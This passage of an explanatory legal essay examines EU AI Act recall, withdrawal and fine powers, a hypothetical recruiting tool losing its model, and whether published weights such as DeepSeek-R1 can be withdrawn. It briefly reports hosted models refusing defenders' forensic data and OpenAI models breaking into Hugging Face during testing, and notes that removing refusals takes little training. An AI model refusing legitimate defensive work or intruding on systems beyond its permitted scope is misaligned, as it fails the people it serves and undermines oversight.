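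A recall would have done little about these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and closing the EU market would not stop a test in the company's own computing centres. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also respond to a recall by saying that it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem. That would address the cause directly, and it would be a mitigation measure under the AI Act.

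### From a question to a fine

Articles 91 to 93 set out the Commission's powers over models, and Article 101 covers fines. The AI Office carries out most of the work under these articles.

| Step | What happens | Can refusal lead to a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The provider must supply documents and answers | Yes, and so can a wrong, incomplete or misleading reply |
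| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model, if necessary with access to its source code | Yes, if the provider denies access |
| Structured dialogue (Article 93(2)) | The AI Office discusses possible measures with the provider | No |
| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | The provider offers measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission makes them binding | The provider need not offer any, and Article 101 has no separate entry for breaking them |
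| Request for measures (Article 93(1)) | The Commission asks the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Yes |

The Commission doesn't have to go through every step. Cornelißen writes that a structured dialogue normally comes before any measure, but according to the European Commission's page for Article 93, the AI Office only "may" start one. The Commission needs an evaluation only before it asks for mitigation, and that evaluation must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The paragraph on restriction, withdrawal and recall adds no condition to the general one that a measure be necessary and appropriate.

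On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to ask a provider to cut off a model's internet access than to ask for the model's recall. Lawmakers can't have wanted that. Since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, and a cautious Commission would do the evaluation first. But it has limited capacity for evaluations. In July, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

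Commitments are the most likely way for a case to end without a recall. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to limit what its agents can access, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the Commission a remedy that fits the incident and spares the provider a dispute over whether it broke the law. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take such commitments into account when it sets a fine.

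### How much force does a "request" have?

A provider is not free to refuse a request under Article 93, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request for information without being fined, and the Commission can fine it for not answering only after requiring the information by formal decision. A request under Article 93 is closer to such a decision, so a provider could probably challenge it in the EU's General Court.

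A request is still weaker than a national authority's order. If the provider refuses, Article 93 gives the Commission no power to act in the provider's place, and the servers may be outside the EU. A rich provider could pay the fine and keep the model available while it fought the case in court. This would be a strange choice for a company with many European business customers, because they would not want to depend on a model whose provider was in open dispute with the regulator.

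The Commission has two other ways to act against ChatGPT. The AI Office can issue an order against the chatbot if it breaches a rule that already applies, because OpenAI made both the chatbot and the model behind it. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Commission said in August it would also classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law. That law allows fines of up to 6% of turnover and, in the worst cases, lets a national court temporarily block access. Neither option covers another company's product that uses an OpenAI model through the API.

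The Commission has not yet asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its first formal step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the break-ins, after the AI Office had found that the documents they volunteered were insufficient. In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings may open in December or January. They would most likely concern whether the companies assessed their risks properly, so a fine or binding commitments are more plausible than a recall.

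### A recruiting tool loses its model

Suppose a Dutch firm sells a recruiting tool to employers across the EU in 2028. The tool sends each CV to an American company's hosted model and shows the employer a score. The Commission asks the American company to withdraw the model, and the company closes its API to customers in the EU.

The Act leaves open whether recalling a model also means recalling the systems built on it, but this hardly matters here because the tool stops working at once.

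The Dutch firm's next obligations depend on why the Commission acted. If the model could break into computer networks, the recruiting tool itself may not have been at fault, and the firm has nothing to recall even though the tool no longer works. If the model marked down older applicants, the tool probably did so too. Article 20 then requires the firm to take corrective action and inform the employers who use the tool. If the tool also presents a risk, the firm must investigate the causes and tell the national authority. A formal recall would still be useful after the API has closed, because it would prevent the firm from switching the same tool back on through another supplier of the model.

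Cornelißen advises companies that depend on a hosted model to build their software so that they can switch models by changing the configuration. This is sensible for a translation app, but switching the recruiting tool's model would probably require a new conformity assessment, unless the firm had assessed a second model from the start and documented the switch as a planned change.

The Dutch firm might also try to reach the old model through an office in the United States. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a model's maker has clearly ruled out its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. The firm would then have duties for both the model and the tool.

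No article expressly requires the American company to warn its API customers before it withdraws a model. The company must give firms that build on the model up-to-date documentation about its capabilities and limits, but this might not include the reason for a withdrawal. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the Dutch firm needs to meet its own duties. A sensible agreement would cover notice of a withdrawal, the reasons for it and the versions affected. A small firm that has to accept standard terms may struggle to get such an agreement.

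An employer can also instruct ChatGPT to rank applicants without using the Dutch firm. Under Article 25(1)(c), whoever changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer would then have to investigate the fault itself, probably with much less technical knowledge than a specialist vendor.

The Commission deals with the model, while a national authority deals with the recruiting tool, because different companies made them. If the national authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Dutch firm can also complain to the AI Office if it thinks the American company has failed to meet its duties.

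Neither authority's measure removes the scores that employers have already saved. A recall under the AI Act covers the system but not its output, so an employer could keep using an existing shortlist after the model and the tool are no longer available. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The applicant may also never learn of the fault, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them does not extend to telling them that its provider later recalled it.

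## Published model weights: DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without its maker's servers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people use, change, sell and pass on copies almost without conditions. It also published six smaller "distilled" models, which it had trained to imitate R1's answers. People who did not want to run R1 themselves could use DeepSeek's app, website or API.

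Data protection authorities soon acted against the app. On 28 January Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the app had gone by 30 January, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The Garante found, among other breaches, that DeepSeek stored data in China without the required safeguards. It ordered the companies, with immediate effect, to definitively limit their processing of data about people in Italy through the service.

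On 6 May, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide for themselves whether to block the app. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should have to judge complex data protection disputes.

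Both authorities objected to what happened to users' data, so it made sense to act against the app. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer does not have to send DeepSeek any data. But if the fault had been in the model, such as a tendency to write insecure code, neither measure would have affected the copies people had downloaded. DeepSeek still had a public R1 page on Hugging Face in April 2025, more than two months after the Italian order.

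### Galactica's demo closed, but its files stayed

Galactica also stayed in circulation after Meta closed its demo in November 2022, because Meta had published the model's weights in five sizes. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* quotes Meta's statement that it had "paused the demo" and that the models were available for researchers. The next day, a Hugging Face employee switched off the box that let visitors to the site try the largest version, according to the edit history of Meta AI's *galactica-120b* (2022).

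The files themselves stayed online. Meta AI's *galactica-30b* page still listed one version's weights in February 2025, and its *galactica 120b* (2022), the page for the largest version, was still up in July 2026.

This probably did little harm, because researchers who know that Galactica invents references can check them, and better models soon replaced it. A model that could help someone break into computer networks would be more dangerous.

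### What each remedy does to a downloaded file

If the Commission found a serious fault in R1 and wanted people to stop using it, preventing further supply would be the easiest part. DeepSeek could delete its own download page in minutes, but the MIT License allows anyone with a copy to upload it elsewhere. Each upload would need a separate takedown, and new ones could appear. A withdrawal in the first few hours might still prevent most copying, because the full model takes up roughly 700 gigabytes and is slow to download. After a few weeks, it would mainly make R1 harder to get for people who did not already have a copy.

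For a downloaded file, return would have to mean deletion. An authority could check whether a company had deleted the file, since Regulation 2019/1020 lets it enter business premises and demand technical information. DeepSeek has no customer list for the downloads, so it could not contact most of the people who have the file.

Taking the model out of service is more promising. A bank that runs R1 on its own servers can stop using it, and probably will if an authority orders it to. That would prevent much of the harm if the model treats loan applicants unfairly. But the authority has to know which companies run R1, and a company might not make public which model its product uses.

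DeepSeek cannot disable R1 remotely, because the model has no licence key to revoke and doesn't need to connect to the company's servers. If R1 had a fault, DeepSeek could publish a repaired version, which careful users would install, but anyone who wanted to exploit the fault would keep the old one.

### Who could receive an order

DeepSeek is R1's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider is the company that develops a model and uploads it, not the site that hosts it. The Commission could therefore send DeepSeek a request under Article 93 to withdraw R1. Because R1 was on the market before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for models. It might argue that it needn't comply with a withdrawal request before then either.

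DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, which could make a fine hard to collect. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, whom the AI Office can contact instead of the provider. But Article 54, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts providers of open-source models unless the model presents systemic risk. A representative couldn't delete DeepSeek's files, and must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaching its duties. That could leave the AI Office without a contact in the EU when it needs one.

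National authorities can act more easily against businesses that use R1. Under Article 79, they can order a deployer, or a firm that has built its own AI system on R1, to take corrective action.

A cloud company that runs R1 on its own servers and sells access to it is harder to classify. If the company adds a chatbot, it is probably the provider of an AI system. If it offers only an API, it may be supplying just the model. The Act defines distributors and importers only for AI systems, and Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission may have no power to make the company stop.

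This gap affects a large market. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, all had published weights.

The definition of a deployer excludes private users, and a hobbyist who shares a copy is not supplying it in the course of business. Authorities also have little power over people outside the EU. Ordinary recalls depend on private individuals cooperating too, but a family with a faulty kettle usually wants a refund, while someone with a free copy of R1 has nothing to gain by deleting it.

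### Can an authority make Hugging Face remove the files?

Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets market surveillance authorities act against online content about a product when there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk. An authority can require that the content be removed from an "online interface", such as a website, or that users be warned there. If this is not done, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the interface.

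It is doubtful whether this power covers R1's weights. The AI Office can use it against some AI systems, such as DeepSeek's own chatbot, but Article 93 contains nothing similar for models. Under EU law, an online interface must also be run by or for a business in the supply chain to give people access to its products. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face might qualify, but a page where a student has uploaded a copy of the weights probably would not.

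Online services must also cooperate with authorities on products "offered for sale" through them. This duty may not cover R1, which is free to download. The same regulation expressly includes free supply in its definition of "making available", so lawmakers could have used that term here if they wanted to cover free products.

An authority could instead send Hugging Face a notice under the Digital Services Act, as Berlin did with the app stores. It would have to explain why the weights are illegal content, which would be easier if the Commission had already asked DeepSeek to withdraw the model. Hugging Face might well remove the files voluntarily. It could also block new uploads that match a digital fingerprint of the originals, but modifying or compressing the model changes the fingerprint.

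### When does a modified model get a new provider?

Many copies in circulation will be modified. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

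The guidelines estimate training compute for large language models with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The formula is for models that use all their parameters on every token. R1 uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it makes sense to count only those in P.

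DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

R1's further training adds a little to this. A third of the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

A firm that adapts R1 to its own work with 100,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each would train on about 100 million tokens. This would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.001% of the original training compute. The firm would need almost 50,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

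A different threshold applies if the firm can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³ operations, about 33 times lower than the threshold for R1. The firm in this example would still use far less compute than that.

Some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's trained refusals, can take very little training, so compute is a poor measure of their risk. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could treat such a version as a new model if the change in risk were significant enough. Otherwise it is unclear whom the Commission should ask to withdraw the modified version, which may have no provider at all unless it still counts as R1, in which case DeepSeek is responsible for a file it may never have seen.

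Distilled models pose a further problem, because they can keep some of the original model's abilities without containing any of its weights. The guidelines don't count the training of the original model towards the compute of the distilled one. Hosted models can be distilled too. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that a White House official alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, withdrawing Fable would leave some of its abilities available in Moonshot's models.

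### The open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to firms that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission can still ask them to withdraw a model, but it may have less information about the model and no contact in the EU.

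The exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but need not publish the training data. R1 can therefore qualify, even though a contributor to the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* called DeepSeek's models "at best 'open weights', not open source". Galactica's ban on commercial use would disqualify it. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) describes the licences of some newer Chinese models as "revenue-gated", and those models would not qualify either.

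The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The figures below use the same formula as for R1, with parameter and token counts from *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), DeepSeek (2026) and *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI).

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
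|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | More than 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Possibly |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Unknown | Over 10²⁵ if above 16 trillion tokens | Probably |

V4-Pro is very close to the threshold. DeepSeek gives the token count only as "more than 32T", and about 34 trillion would be enough to reach it. The total must also include later training, which alone could push the model over. The guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so an estimate could fall on either side. DeepSeek's technical documentation for V4 describes the MIT License as free and open-source, but it gives no compute figure and names no EU representative. If V4-Pro is over the threshold, DeepSeek needs a representative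 and must notify the Commission.

Kimi K3 would pass the threshold if it was trained on only slightly more data than Kimi K2. V4-Pro was trained on at least twice as much, so K3 very likely passes it.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. CERRE (2025) warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Raising the threshold would leave the AI Office fewer models to supervise, but V4-Pro could then keep the open-source exemption.

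### Should models face stricter checks before publication?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that developers should assess the most capable models especially carefully before publishing their weights, because publication cannot be undone. They wrote that the risks of publication might outweigh the benefits for some models, and suggested alternatives such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers controlled access.

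*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, accepted that developers can't withdraw access to published weights. But it argued that the case for restrictions depends on marginal risk, meaning the harm a published model makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. It found that most research on misuse had not measured this.

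Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises further evidence of dangerous capabilities, an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Attackers might be able to do the same with a hosted model, so the report alone doesn't establish the marginal risk of publishing weights. But a hosted model's provider can close an attacker's account, which isn't possible when the attacker is running a downloaded copy.

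Published models also help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack. According to ComplexDiscovery, leading American hosted models had refused to process the forensic data because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

Another reply to Seger and colleagues is that recalls of physical goods are incomplete too. European Commission survey work suggests that about a third of EU consumers keep using recalled products, but nobody argues that this is a reason to ban the sale of goods such as kettles.

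The comparison works for harms from ordinary use. If a published model gives bad medical advice, persuading most hospitals and app developers to replace it would prevent most of the harm. The comparison is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because the people who keep the model may be the ones who want to cause harm. A leftover model can also be copied thousands of times, unlike a leftover kettle.

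The case for stricter checks is therefore strongest for models that could help people carry out serious attacks. The Act already provides a basis for these checks where a model has systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, risk assessment may include more thorough measures before key decisions in a model's life, and publishing the weights is clearly one of those decisions.

Regulators may also get some warning of dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Such abilities will therefore often appear in closed models first, giving the AI Office a few months to decide what to test for.

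A developer could also offer a new model through an API for a few months before publishing its weights. OpenAI found and reversed its faulty GPT-4o update within days because it still controlled every copy. The delay would disadvantage users who need to keep their data on their own computers, and some faults would still emerge only after publication.
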